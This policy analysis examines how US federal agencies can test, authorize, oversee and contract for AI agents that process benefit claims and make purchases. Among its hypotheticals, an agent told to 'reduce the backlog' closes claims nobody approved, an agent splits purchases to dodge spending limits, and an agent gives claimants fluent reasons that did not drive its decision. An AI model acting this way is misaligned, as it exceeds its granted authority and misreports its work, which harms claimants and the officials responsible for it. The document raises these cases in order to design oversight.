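OMB allows agencies to test a vendor's AI by querying it and observing the outputs. For an agent, this can be misleading if the testers score each output separately.

Assume that the benefits agent takes twenty steps to process a claim, such as reading a payslip, searching for an earnings record and choosing whether to write to the claimant. Testers check each kind of step and find it right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

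0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The agent therefore completes about 67% of claims without an error. To complete 98% without an error, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

Independence means that the chance of getting one step right is the same whether the other steps went well or badly. This is unlikely to hold for real claims, because a blurred photograph, for example, makes several steps harder at once. Errors therefore tend to fall on the same claims, leaving more claims without any. If every error fell on the same 2% of claims, 98% would be flawless. If no two errors fell on the same claim, each of the twenty steps would spoil a different 2%, and only 60% would be flawless. The agency cannot tell from the per-step figure alone where its agent falls between 60% and 98%.

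An error in one step can also cause errors in later steps. An agent that misreads an employer's name may look up the wrong earnings record and then confidently request documents that do not exist. A test that gives every step a correct input will not show how errors carry over.

A flawed run does not always produce a wrong decision. The agent may catch its own mistake, or the mistake may be harmless, such as a misspelled street name. So the agency needs to know how often the final outcome is right, which it can learn only by running claims from start to finish. Even a hundred old claims with known outcomes would distinguish an agent that gets two thirds right from one that gets 98% right. They would be too few to find an error that harms one claimant in a thousand, which is a reason to keep monitoring after deployment. Tests on whole claims are also a better fit than tests on separate queries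 for OMB's requirement that testing reflect real-world outcomes.

### Agents without a fixed use

All of this assumes that someone has identified the use. An agency that buys a claims agent knows what it is for, but an agency that gives 10,000 employees a general-purpose agent doesn't know what each of them will use it for. An employee has it summarize a policy on Monday and asks it on Tuesday which of 300 claims look fraudulent. Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but no one has tested the agent for it, assessed its impact or formally accepted the risk. Critics can fairly object that a rule for named uses will not constrain a tool whose use changes from one request to the next.

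OMB's reporting rules give this objection some support. OMB says it is impractical to require a separate entry for every use of off-the-shelf AI, and it exempts common uses such as sorting incoming email. At the benefits agency, how email is sorted could determine whether a claimant's reply reaches the file before the 30 days run out.

Defenders of the rule can answer that people are affected by how an agency uses a tool, not by the tool itself. A model needs an appeals process if it decides claims, but not if it drafts the staff newsletter. A rule about models would be too strict for the newsletter or too loose for the claims, and it would need rewriting with every new product. OMB also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, even if it resembles something on the list of common uses. The email sorter would need its own entry once its output became a principal basis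 for closing claims. Kupor applies the same logic to repurposed output, saying that using aggregate hiring statistics to make a decision about one person is "a distinct use" that needs its own assessment.

The defenders are right about what the rule should cover, but their answer depends on someone noticing when a new use begins. The employee with 300 claims may think of Tuesday's request as a quick question. An agent can also change the use by itself. If a manager tells it to "reduce the backlog", it may start closing old claims, which nobody had proposed as a use of AI.

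The agency can prevent that by matching the agent's permissions to the uses it has assessed. A general-purpose agent with no write access to the case system cannot close a claim, however it interprets the manager's instruction. But it can still flag claims that look fraudulent if an employee pastes them in. There, the agency has to rely on training, spot checks of what employees ask the agent to do, or blocking claim files from the agent.

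## Official authority: which acts need a human decision

Even if the benefits agency has tested its agent and monitors it as OMB requires, a claimant's lawyer may ask who denied the claim. Congress gives officials the power to decide claims and spend money, and an AI agent is not an official. Following M-25-21 does not ensure that an official made the decision, because its oversight practice does not require a person to approve each one.

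The legal question has three parts: whether software may perform the act, whether a contractor may perform it, and which official is responsible for it. The well-known rules on what government may outsource do not settle all three. For example, a rule that bars a company from deciding claims does not determine what an agency's own software may decide.

### Functions reserved for federal employees

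The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act) defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), the part of OMB that directs purchasing policy, adopted this definition for the whole executive branch in Policy Letter 11-01 and added two tests. Federal employees must perform any function that meets either test.

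One test for whether a function is inherently governmental is whether it exercises sovereign power by its nature. Arresting people and sentencing them to prison do, however little choice the person doing them has. The other test is whether the function involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action where others were open. A function doesn't meet this second test if existing rules already set the range of acceptable decisions and officials exercise meaningful oversight, with final approval where necessary. The definition expressly covers judgments about entitlements, but it normally excludes gathering information, giving advice and routine internal work such as running the mailroom.

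Under the policy letter, a contractor can exceed its permitted role without formally deciding anything if its work is so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively preempts the officials' own decision. To prevent that, the agency needs enough trained employees to evaluate the work independently. If time pressure or other conditions make that impossible, the agency may have to do the work itself.

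*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of Part 7 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, lists work that contractors may not do, including adjudication (other than arbitration and similar methods), awarding contracts, disbursing most public funds, interviewing job applicants and drafting replies to Congress. Before an agency seeks bids, a designated official must state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental.

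The overhaul hardly changed these rules. Schwabe's line-by-line comparison, *Part 7* (2025), shows mostly plain-language edits. For example, "the direct conduct of criminal investigations" became "directly conducting" them, while "awarding contracts" stayed the same. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025) put the new text into effect for GSA from November 2025 and listed Policy Letter 11-01 among the requirements it retained. Nearly every agency has adopted similar deviations, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). *7.503 Policy* shows that the codified regulation still had the older wording in March 2026.

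A June 2026 proposal could matter more for agents. It would move the discussion of inherently governmental functions to FAR Part 37, which covers service contracts, and define service contracts as those whose primary purpose is obtaining services. Vendors often sell agents as software subscriptions, so an agency that regarded its subscription as a product might conclude that nobody had to write the determination, even if the product would be deciding claims. The current text partly guards against this by separately making agency heads responsible for ensuring that *no* contract results in a contractor performing an inherently governmental function.

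These texts divide work between public employees and private companies, and none of them mentions machines. Courts have a limited role in enforcing the division. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, even a ruling that a function is inherently governmental under the Constitution would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out.

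### The same agent under two operators

Suppose first that the agency runs the benefits agent. Its employees write the instructions, control the accounts and can switch the agent off, while a vendor supplies the model. On the ordinary reading of the rules on contractors, no contractor is performing the function, just as a company that sells spreadsheets is not calculating benefits. Those rules therefore do not prohibit the agent from denying a claim.

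A stricter reading is possible because the FAIR Act's definition requires performance by federal employees, and software isn't an employee. The policy letter is also meant to ensure that government action results from informed, independent judgments by officials accountable to the president. If no employee looks at a claim, it is a stretch to call the denial an employee's work.

The ordinary reading seems legally better, because Congress wrote the FAIR Act to find work that private firms might do. But that reading depends on the agency actually being in charge. If the vendor had tuned the model to treat certain employers' payslips as suspect, and the agency neither knew nor could change this, the vendor would in effect be making part of the eligibility policy.

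Suppose a contractor runs the agent in its own operations center and receives a fee for each claim. Its staff write the instructions and handle the exceptions. The rules apply in full, even though software makes the decisions. The contractor may collect documents and draft findings, but it may not deny a claim.

The agency also cannot solve the problem by having a few employees sign whatever arrives. If the contractor's agent drafts 2,000 denials a day and three employees sign them, each denial gets about 43 seconds of an employee's eight-hour day, which is hard to reconcile with independent evaluation.

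| Act | Agent run by the agency | Agent run by a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents and draft findings | Outsourcing rules do not apply | Allowed if employees can evaluate the work independently |
| Deny a claim | Outsourcing rules do not apply; an official's authority must cover it | Barred as adjudication |
| Buy supplies within a set price range | Outsourcing rules do not apply; purchasing authority must cover it | Allowed if the agency sets reasonable conditions |
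| Award a government contract | Outsourcing rules do not apply; a contracting officer's authority must cover it | Barred |

### Delegating power to something that is not an official

Statutes usually give a power to the head of an agency, who delegates it in writing to people in particular posts. Courts generally presume that Congress allows this. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to extend that presumption to outside parties, saying that delegation to them requires clear authorization from Congress. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to administer a telephone subsidy, but only because the agency kept the power to decide.

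An AI agent is neither a subordinate official nor an outside party. No general statute lets an agency head delegate power to software, and no federal court appears to have decided whether one may. The overhaul of the acquisition rules did not address the question either. It kept the existing statute on delegating procurement powers, according to the Commerce Department (2025).

The agency would be legally safer if it treated the agent as a tool that an official uses to act. For example, the head of claims could sign a rule under which the agent closes a claim when a specified document is missing, the claimant has received two reminders and 30 days have passed. Closures that met those conditions would be the official's decisions, made in advance, but the rule would not cover any other closure.

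This approach gets weaker as the agent's discretion grows. An official who adopts "income above the limit" as a ground for denial can roughly predict which claims the agent will deny, but telling it to deny claims that "lack credibility" is closer to handing over the decision. German administrative law has drawn a similar line since 2017, allowing a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits one and the authority has no discretion.

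US courts have long held that when a statute requires a hearing, whoever decides must consider the evidence. The Supreme Court said so in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), though it allowed subordinates to sift and analyze the evidence first. Claimants can seldom prove that an official failed to consider the evidence, because a later decision in the same litigation sharply limited questions about how officials reach their conclusions. Logs might make this slightly easier to prove, since a case system may record that an official approved a denial four seconds after opening the file, while paper files rarely showed how long anyone spent reading them.

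Another danger is that an agency might later use the absence of a human decision against a person who trusted the machine. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his tax debt for a lump sum. The court held, by two judges to one, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. The ruling has no force in the United States.

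### The agent signs a denial

The signature on a denial letter sent by an agent is easy to get wrong. The Government Paperwork Elimination Act of 1998, which covers dealings with agencies, defines an electronic signature as a method that identifies a particular person as the source of a message and indicates that person's approval. If the letter is signed "M. Ortiz, Claims Examiner" but Ortiz has neither seen it nor approved the rule behind it, it carries her name without her approval. The agency could instead send the letter in its own name and identify the official responsible for automated decisions.

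The agency also has to give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written request must briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. Benefit statutes often require more. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that due process requires a hearing before an agency stops someone's welfare payments, and that the decision maker should state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

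A language model can quickly write fluent reasons for a decision, but they may not describe what led to it. An agent might deny a claim because it misread a wage, then write that the claimant failed to prove residence. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court can uphold the denial only on the grounds the agency gave. If the file proves residence, the denial fails, even if the agency later finds a better reason.

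A court may reject an official's stated reason if something else drove the decision, even when the file happens to support that reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a cabinet secretary's explanation because the evidence showed that it was contrived. That case concerned the secretary's motives, and no court appears to have applied it to a model's output.

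The agency can avoid much of the problem by having the agent enter the wage, the household size and the page where it found each one. Ordinary software would then compare the income with the legal limit and fill in the letter from the same fields. The reasons would match the decision because both would come from the same findings, and Ortiz could check those findings against the file. This doesn't work for judgments such as whether a claimant had good cause for filing late, which an employee should make.

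Most American experience with automated decisions comes from the states. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to automatically accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 determinations made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The case concerned inadequate notice and the lack of a chance to respond before the state took claimants' money, and it did not establish that a human must make every determination.

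### The agent places an order

Suppose the agency also lets an AI agent buy office equipment. Only people with purchasing authority can bind the government to a contract. A contracting officer's authority comes from a warrant, a written appointment that states the limits of that authority. Employees with purchase cards need a simpler written delegation for small purchases, up to $15,000 for most goods. An AI agent can't hold a warrant or a delegation, so it has to act within an employee's authority.

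If an AI agent orders 4,000 scanners instead of 40, the seller may have no contract. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that the government's representative has exceeded their authority. An authorized official can sometimes ratify an unauthorized purchase, but doesn't have to.

Private companies are less able to avoid being bound by their computers' mistakes. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That reasoning applies poorly to AI agents, but the result may still be fair because the company chose to use the machine.

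The federal e-signature statute (the E-SIGN Act of 2000) comes closest to answering whether software may make a contract. Under the Act, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review at the time. The definition is broad enough to cover a modern AI agent, and it means that not every contract requires a human click.

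The provision removes only one objection to the contract, that software was involved. It does not create purchasing authority, so attribution still depends on the warrant. It also covers only transactions in business, consumer or commercial affairs. Buying scanners fits that description, but denying a public benefit probably does not. The statute separately excludes notices that end health insurance or health benefits. No federal court appears to have applied the provision to an order that an AI agent placed for an agency.

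The federal government already buys some things without a person approving each purchase. For years the Defense Logistics Agency has used conventional software to compare quotes and make awards for many small orders, following rules set by contracting staff. An AI agent that chose among quotes by weighing quality and reputation would have much more discretion. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

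The order must also fit the money available. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officers and employees from committing more money than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law allows it. An employee who breaks the rule can face suspension or dismissal, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime. The Act applies to officers and employees, not AI agents, so if an agent overspends, the employee who authorized it to spend could be the one who violated the Act.

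Several copies of an agent can overspend an appropriation even if each one checks the balance first. For example, $30,000 might be left when three copies each try to buy equipment for $12,000. If each checks the balance before the others' orders appear in the accounts, each finds enough money and places its order, and together they commit $36,000. The accounting system can prevent this by reserving the money before it releases each order, so that the third request fails.

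A small purchase can also expose the government to unlimited liability if the agent clicks "I agree" on terms that make the government cover all the vendor's future losses. Accepting those terms promises money that Congress never appropriated. A standard FAR clause makes such promises unenforceable against the government, even when an authorized user clicks to accept them. The agency should still block the agent from accepting new terms, because the clause applies only to contracts that contain it.

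### Ten thousand approvals a day

Agencies usually respond to these uncertainties by having a person approve what the agent proposes, so that a person makes the decision on each act. At high volume, this requires many reviewers. If the agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the agency needs about 333 hours of review a day. That would fill the eight-hour days of about 42 people, with no allowance for breaks, leave or claims that take longer. At ten minutes each, which is more realistic for reading a disputed file, the agency would need 209 people.

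Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security manager, had this sort of shortage in mind when he called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a summit in October 2026. Will reported that Rojas would let agents run unattended only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and had a strong buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. Rojas also wanted vendors to improve the AI in their products, and he favored national regulation, citing railroads and nuclear energy as precedents.

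His department, USDA, takes a different official position, describing human judgment, accountability and oversight as essential in all of its AI activities. Department slides published by the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) require users of generative AI to review its work manually for errors and bias. That requirement is much easier to follow when an employee drafts text with a chatbot than when an agent works through a queue.

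Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who defended keeping humans in the loop, stressed how serious a security threat AI already poses. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for what happens. This is a good argument against blaming the agent, but it is less clearly an argument for having a human approve every action, because the adult could also lock the gun away or unload it.

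Rojas's conditions concern security, not whether the agent decides claims correctly. His staffing argument also holds only for agents the agency runs itself. If a contractor runs the agent on work close to an inherently governmental function, a lack of qualified reviewers is a reason under Policy Letter 11-01 not to contract the work out.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The case for human approval assumes that reviewers notice when the machine is wrong, which experiments give reason to doubt. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not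 eliminate it.

Training people to use AI may not stop them from relying on its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors saw a chatbot's advice on six cases, and for one group the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. The study was small, and the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

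More reassuringly, participants in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, did not defer more to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). This does not show that they would catch the algorithm's mistakes, since people can also defer too much to experts. The last experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made civil servants unusually wary.

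*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

That last result matters for an agency whose agent is usually right. Suppose 2% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are wrong, and the 42 reviewers catch half of those 200 errors. If the reviewers also wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct actions, they introduce 98 new errors, and the daily total falls only from 200 to 198. These numbers are invented, but an agency could measure its own reviewers' rates by slipping files with known answers into their queue.

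These experiments mostly tested people making one judgment at a time with advice in front of them. Reviewing an agent's queue is probably harder, because errors are rare and some occur in steps the reviewer never sees. But an agency can give reviewers more time and better information than a short experiment does. It could require Ortiz to record her own view of the income before she sees the agent's, at least on some claims. Because this would take longer than clicking "approve", the agency would have a reason to require it less often.

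### Using fewer human decisions

An agency that cannot review everything well has to choose what to review, most naturally by how much harm an error would do and how much judgment the act requires. The benefits agent might send reminders by itself, while an employee decides every denial that depends on a claimant's credibility. The agency could also let the agent approve straightforward claims but never deny one. This rule protects claimants and reduces the number of reviews, but it also leads to more wrongful payments, which the agency may struggle to recover.

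The agency should use fixed rules to decide which cases need a human decision, rather than leave that choice to the agent, because a confident mistake will look like an easy case. For instance, the rules could require a human decision whenever someone's payments would stop, however confident the agent is.

Random sampling helps with the errors that such rules miss. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen actions and find no errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions were wrong, assuming the reviewers recognize errors. At ten minutes per action, this takes 50 hours, or about seven reviewers instead of 42. But sampling measures the error rate and does little for individuals. If 1% of the day's 10,000 actions are wrong, the sample will contain about three of the 100 errors, and the people affected by the other 97 will get no help from it.

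Limits on purchase value are simple to enforce, and the acquisition rules already use them for people. The agency would need to limit total spending as well as each order, because an agent that may spend $500 at a time can place the same order a thousand times. It should also check whether the agent has split purchases to stay under the limit. The acquisition regulation forbids employees to split purchases this way, but an agent told to get equipment quickly might do it without being told to evade the rule.

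In many cases, being able to reverse an agent's action is worth more than an employee's rushed approval. A seller may accept the cancellation of an order within a day, and the agency can hold a denial for a week while the claimant checks and corrects the findings. Restoring the file does not undo every effect, however. A claimant who misses a rent payment may lose an apartment even if the agency pays in full a month later. When a missed payment could cause such harm, the agency should keep paying until an employee has decided the claim.

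## Contract terms: who decides what a purchased agent may be used for

The benefits agency can reserve some decisions for its employees, but the company that made the model behind its agent may have its own rules about how customers use the model. The purchase contract determines whose rules prevail, what the vendor may do with claimants' papers and must tell the agency, and how the agency can end the arrangement.

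### How a contract limits an agent

A contract binds the parties that sign it, so it limits an agent only through what those parties build, disclose and switch off. The statement of work sets the scope, so if the agency orders software that drafts findings, the vendor can deliver it without any tool for closing claims. But a contract for drafting software doesn't stop an agency administrator from adding that tool later.

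Data rights terms determine who owns the claims, the agent's summaries and its logs, and whether the vendor may train models on them. Other terms keep the agency informed by requiring notices from the vendor or giving the agency a right to test the product. The agency can also suspend its use of the agent or terminate the contract. It can normally terminate for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done, or for cause if the vendor fails to perform.

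Most large AI companies also publish a usage policy, which lists uses they forbid or allow only with precautions. Customers usually accept it along with the terms of service. The company can enforce the policy by monitoring for violations and suspending customers' accounts. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests or run filters that block them, which can sometimes prevent a forbidden use.

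### OMB's two memoranda on buying AI

M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, mostly protects the agency as a customer. Contracts must bar vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercial or public models unless the agency explicitly consents. Agencies must also avoid depending on a single supplier, for instance by getting the right to move their data elsewhere. When they buy high-impact AI, the contract must let them follow the minimum practices in M-25-21, such as testing before deployment. OMB expects agencies to monitor performance but lets them decide what level is acceptable.

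M-26-04, which OMB issued in December 2025, concerns the content of a language model's answers. It carries out the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which lets agencies buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should be accurate and objective and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, it should be a nonpartisan tool. OMB told agencies to make compliance a condition of their contracts and to collect basic documents from vendors, including the usage policy.

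These principles have little to do with an agent's actions. If the benefits agent misreads a payslip and closes a valid claim, it has neither expressed an ideology nor answered a factual question. The truth-seeking principle might apply if the agent then gave the claimant a false reason for the closure, but the claimant would have lost the benefit either way.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

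GSA turned much of this policy into a standard clause, 552.239-7001. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), GSA issued the first draft on March 6, 2026. It gave contractors until March 20 to comment, then extended the deadline to April 3. GSA (2026) invited comments on a revised draft from June 17 to August 3. It received more than 75 comments and adopted the final text as a class deviation around the end of September.

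| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model will process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other companies | Contractor answers for whoever provides the AI | Separate duties for four roles in the supply chain | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
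| License | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | No reported return to the March wording |
| Unbiased AI | Commercial efforts to ensure compliance | Must ensure compliance | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

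*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) called the June text a significant revision. Most of the changes favored suppliers, but Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the change to the duty on unbiased AI did not, because GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts". The final clause reversed that change and left out the list of principles, but contractors must still provide related documentation on request.

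The notice duty also became narrower. The June version gave contractors 72 hours to report any known failure to follow the clause, according to Venable (2026), a law firm. The final version gives them 72 hours to report a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

**Human oversight and traceability.** GSA kept only some of the first draft's requirements for overseeing agents. The March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". An agentic system had to summarize its steps between input and output, give a rationale whenever it routed work to a different model, and provide links to and excerpts from the sources it used.

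According to Zava, the final clause requires contractors to summarize an agentic system's recorded intermediate actions, its model choices, its sources and the access that human reviewers had, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may offer an interim substitute and make best efforts to develop the missing capability. The agency must be able to retrieve the summary and an administrative audit trail through a documented software interface.

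GSA added that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency can therefore use the summary to find out which records the benefits agent opened before closing a claim, but should not treat it as proof of why the agent closed the claim.

Zava's account does not mention a duty to let the government intervene while an agent is working. The right to suspend the model at any time only partly makes up for this, because the benefits agency might want to hold one doubtful closure for a caseworker without stopping the other thirty-nine that day. If the product doesn't already allow that, the agency should ask for the feature in the order.

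According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's contracting officers may use new contract language as soon as it appears and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date, which for the AI clause was October 19. They may add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. An agency that bought its agent in August may therefore still be using it under older terms. GSA also planned to include the clause in a November 6 update to its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts, which should extend it to many existing suppliers.

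### Restricting the agent or removing its maker's restrictions

The clause's title refers to safeguarding, and some of its terms do restrict what the vendor or the model may do. But the March draft also contained terms that would have removed restrictions imposed by the model's maker.

The draft granted the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing to produce output or conduct an analysis because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that contractors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

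Under that exception, an agency's freedom to use a model for a task would, oddly, have depended on whether the safeguard was trained into the model or added separately. A maker that had trained a model to refuse the task could apparently have left the refusal in place, since removing it might require retraining, but a maker that blocked the same task with a separate filter would have had to switch the filter off.

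Even a data protection term can weaken a vendor's control over how its agent is used. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, which would have let the vendor's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This would protect claimants, because fewer strangers would read their medical papers, but it would also make it harder for the vendor to detect breaches of its usage policy.

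According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft pulled back from the broad license. Neither Wiley's alert nor Will's reporting on the final text describes the license returning. A vendor's usage policy still does not control a federal customer, because the final clause overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, including terms an employee accepts by clicking.

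GSA's general terms for commercial products also limit suppliers. Under the July 2026 version in Koses's memorandum, a supplier may not revoke or suspend the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. If the supplier thinks an agency has broken the agreement, it must bring a claim under federal law and keep performing in the meantime. The supplier also needs the government's agreement to change its terms in a way that materially limits the government's rights, so a new prohibition in a usage policy would not automatically bind an agency that had already signed.

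Suppose the benefits agent's maker forbids customers to deny essential benefits without human review, but the agency lets the agent deny simple claims anyway. The prohibition may still be part of the contract if nothing in the GSA clause conflicts with it. But the maker could not just cut off the agency's access, and the agent might deny thousands of claims before anyone resolved the dispute.

In this example, the maker's rule protects claimants more than the government's own rules do, since OMB does not require a person to approve each denial. Other restrictions could block legitimate work, such as a ban on handling any question about drugs that keeps a benefits agent from reading a prescription receipt. A contract term that removes the maker's restrictions would help in the second case but harm claimants in the first, so an agency should ask what each restriction prevents before negotiating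 to remove it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The fight over usage policies became public in February 2026, the month on GSA's first draft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been working for the Defense Department under an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls this demand an ultimatum. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in its terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

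Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. It also said that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet adequately address this kind of surveillance. The company said it supported nearly all other military uses.

The department replied that it did not intend to use the models for either purpose. It objected in principle to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Officials answer to the president, Congress and the courts, whereas a company can change its usage policy whenever it likes. The department also feared that a supplier might withhold a tool during an operation.

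On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. At almost the same time, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said it would keep control of its technical safeguards and named limits similar to Anthropic's.

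Anthropic sued in March, and the courts initially disagreed. On March 26, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the department's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. The judge accepted that the department could stop using Claude and buy from someone else. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. Both were interim rulings about the government's sanctions, and neither decided whether a supplier can hold an agency to a usage policy.

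Civilian agencies are buying Claude again. On October 27, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA had expanded its purchasing agreement with Anthropic. Agencies can get 40% off usage-based prices with no minimum purchase.

The department has a good point about accountability, because voters have no way to change a vendor's usage policy that prevents something Congress has authorized, and the vendor may not even have to explain it. But "lawful" is a weak limit where no law deals with the use. For example, no general federal statute requires a human to decide a benefits claim, so a license for any lawful purpose would let an agency leave the decision to an agent unless the law governing that benefit required a human.

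An agency and a vendor that disagree about permitted uses can decline to do business with each other. The agency then looks for a less restrictive product, and the vendor gives up the sale. The Anthropic dispute was unusual because the government also tried to limit the company's business with others. Whatever the courts decide, another vendor might reasonably conclude that insisting on its usage policy is risky, even when its contract allows it to.

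### Objections to the clause

Civil liberties groups worried most about political pressure on AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology jointly objected to the unbiased AI requirements in the June draft. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final version would do far less harm, but that an official could still use its wording on accuracy and objectivity to try to "force the hand of a vendor".

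Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". She supports testing for bias but said that people would understand "ideological" differently and that officials could use the word as an excuse to reject a vendor. The concern is more serious because the government may now suspend a model at any time. In June it could suspend one only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, which implied that a suspension required such problems.

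Suppliers objected to the clause's scope. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from a coalition of government suppliers, argued that nobody could tell when data had been "processed by" a language model. The coalition also thought the draft departed from ordinary commercial practice, which conflicted with the administration's aim of adopting commercial AI. PSC (2026), a trade association for contractors, welcomed the narrower license but asked for a phased start and more limited government claims to data and intellectual property.

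A contractor that resells another company's model may also have no power over the model's developer. BSA, which represents software companies, told GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" duties to the developers of language models. Jenner & Block noted that some developers have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting a government contract. A contractor that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no relationship with its developer.

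*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the clause. They worried about the unbiased AI principles and about losing access to open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who wrote the model.

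GSA adopted much of Nvidia's approach, as Will reported in October. A subcontractor's duties now depend on whether it handles government data, and the contractor must make "best efforts" to vet the subcontractor. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This exemption does not cover open-weight models.

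Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called for a clearer test of what information about the government's use of AI needs protection. GSA later included something close to that test in the final clause, under the term "government usage context". The term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or let someone infer its nonpublic activities, even if they do so only in combination. Tillipman still considers the executive order's requirement for unbiased AI unworkable, both technically and contractually.

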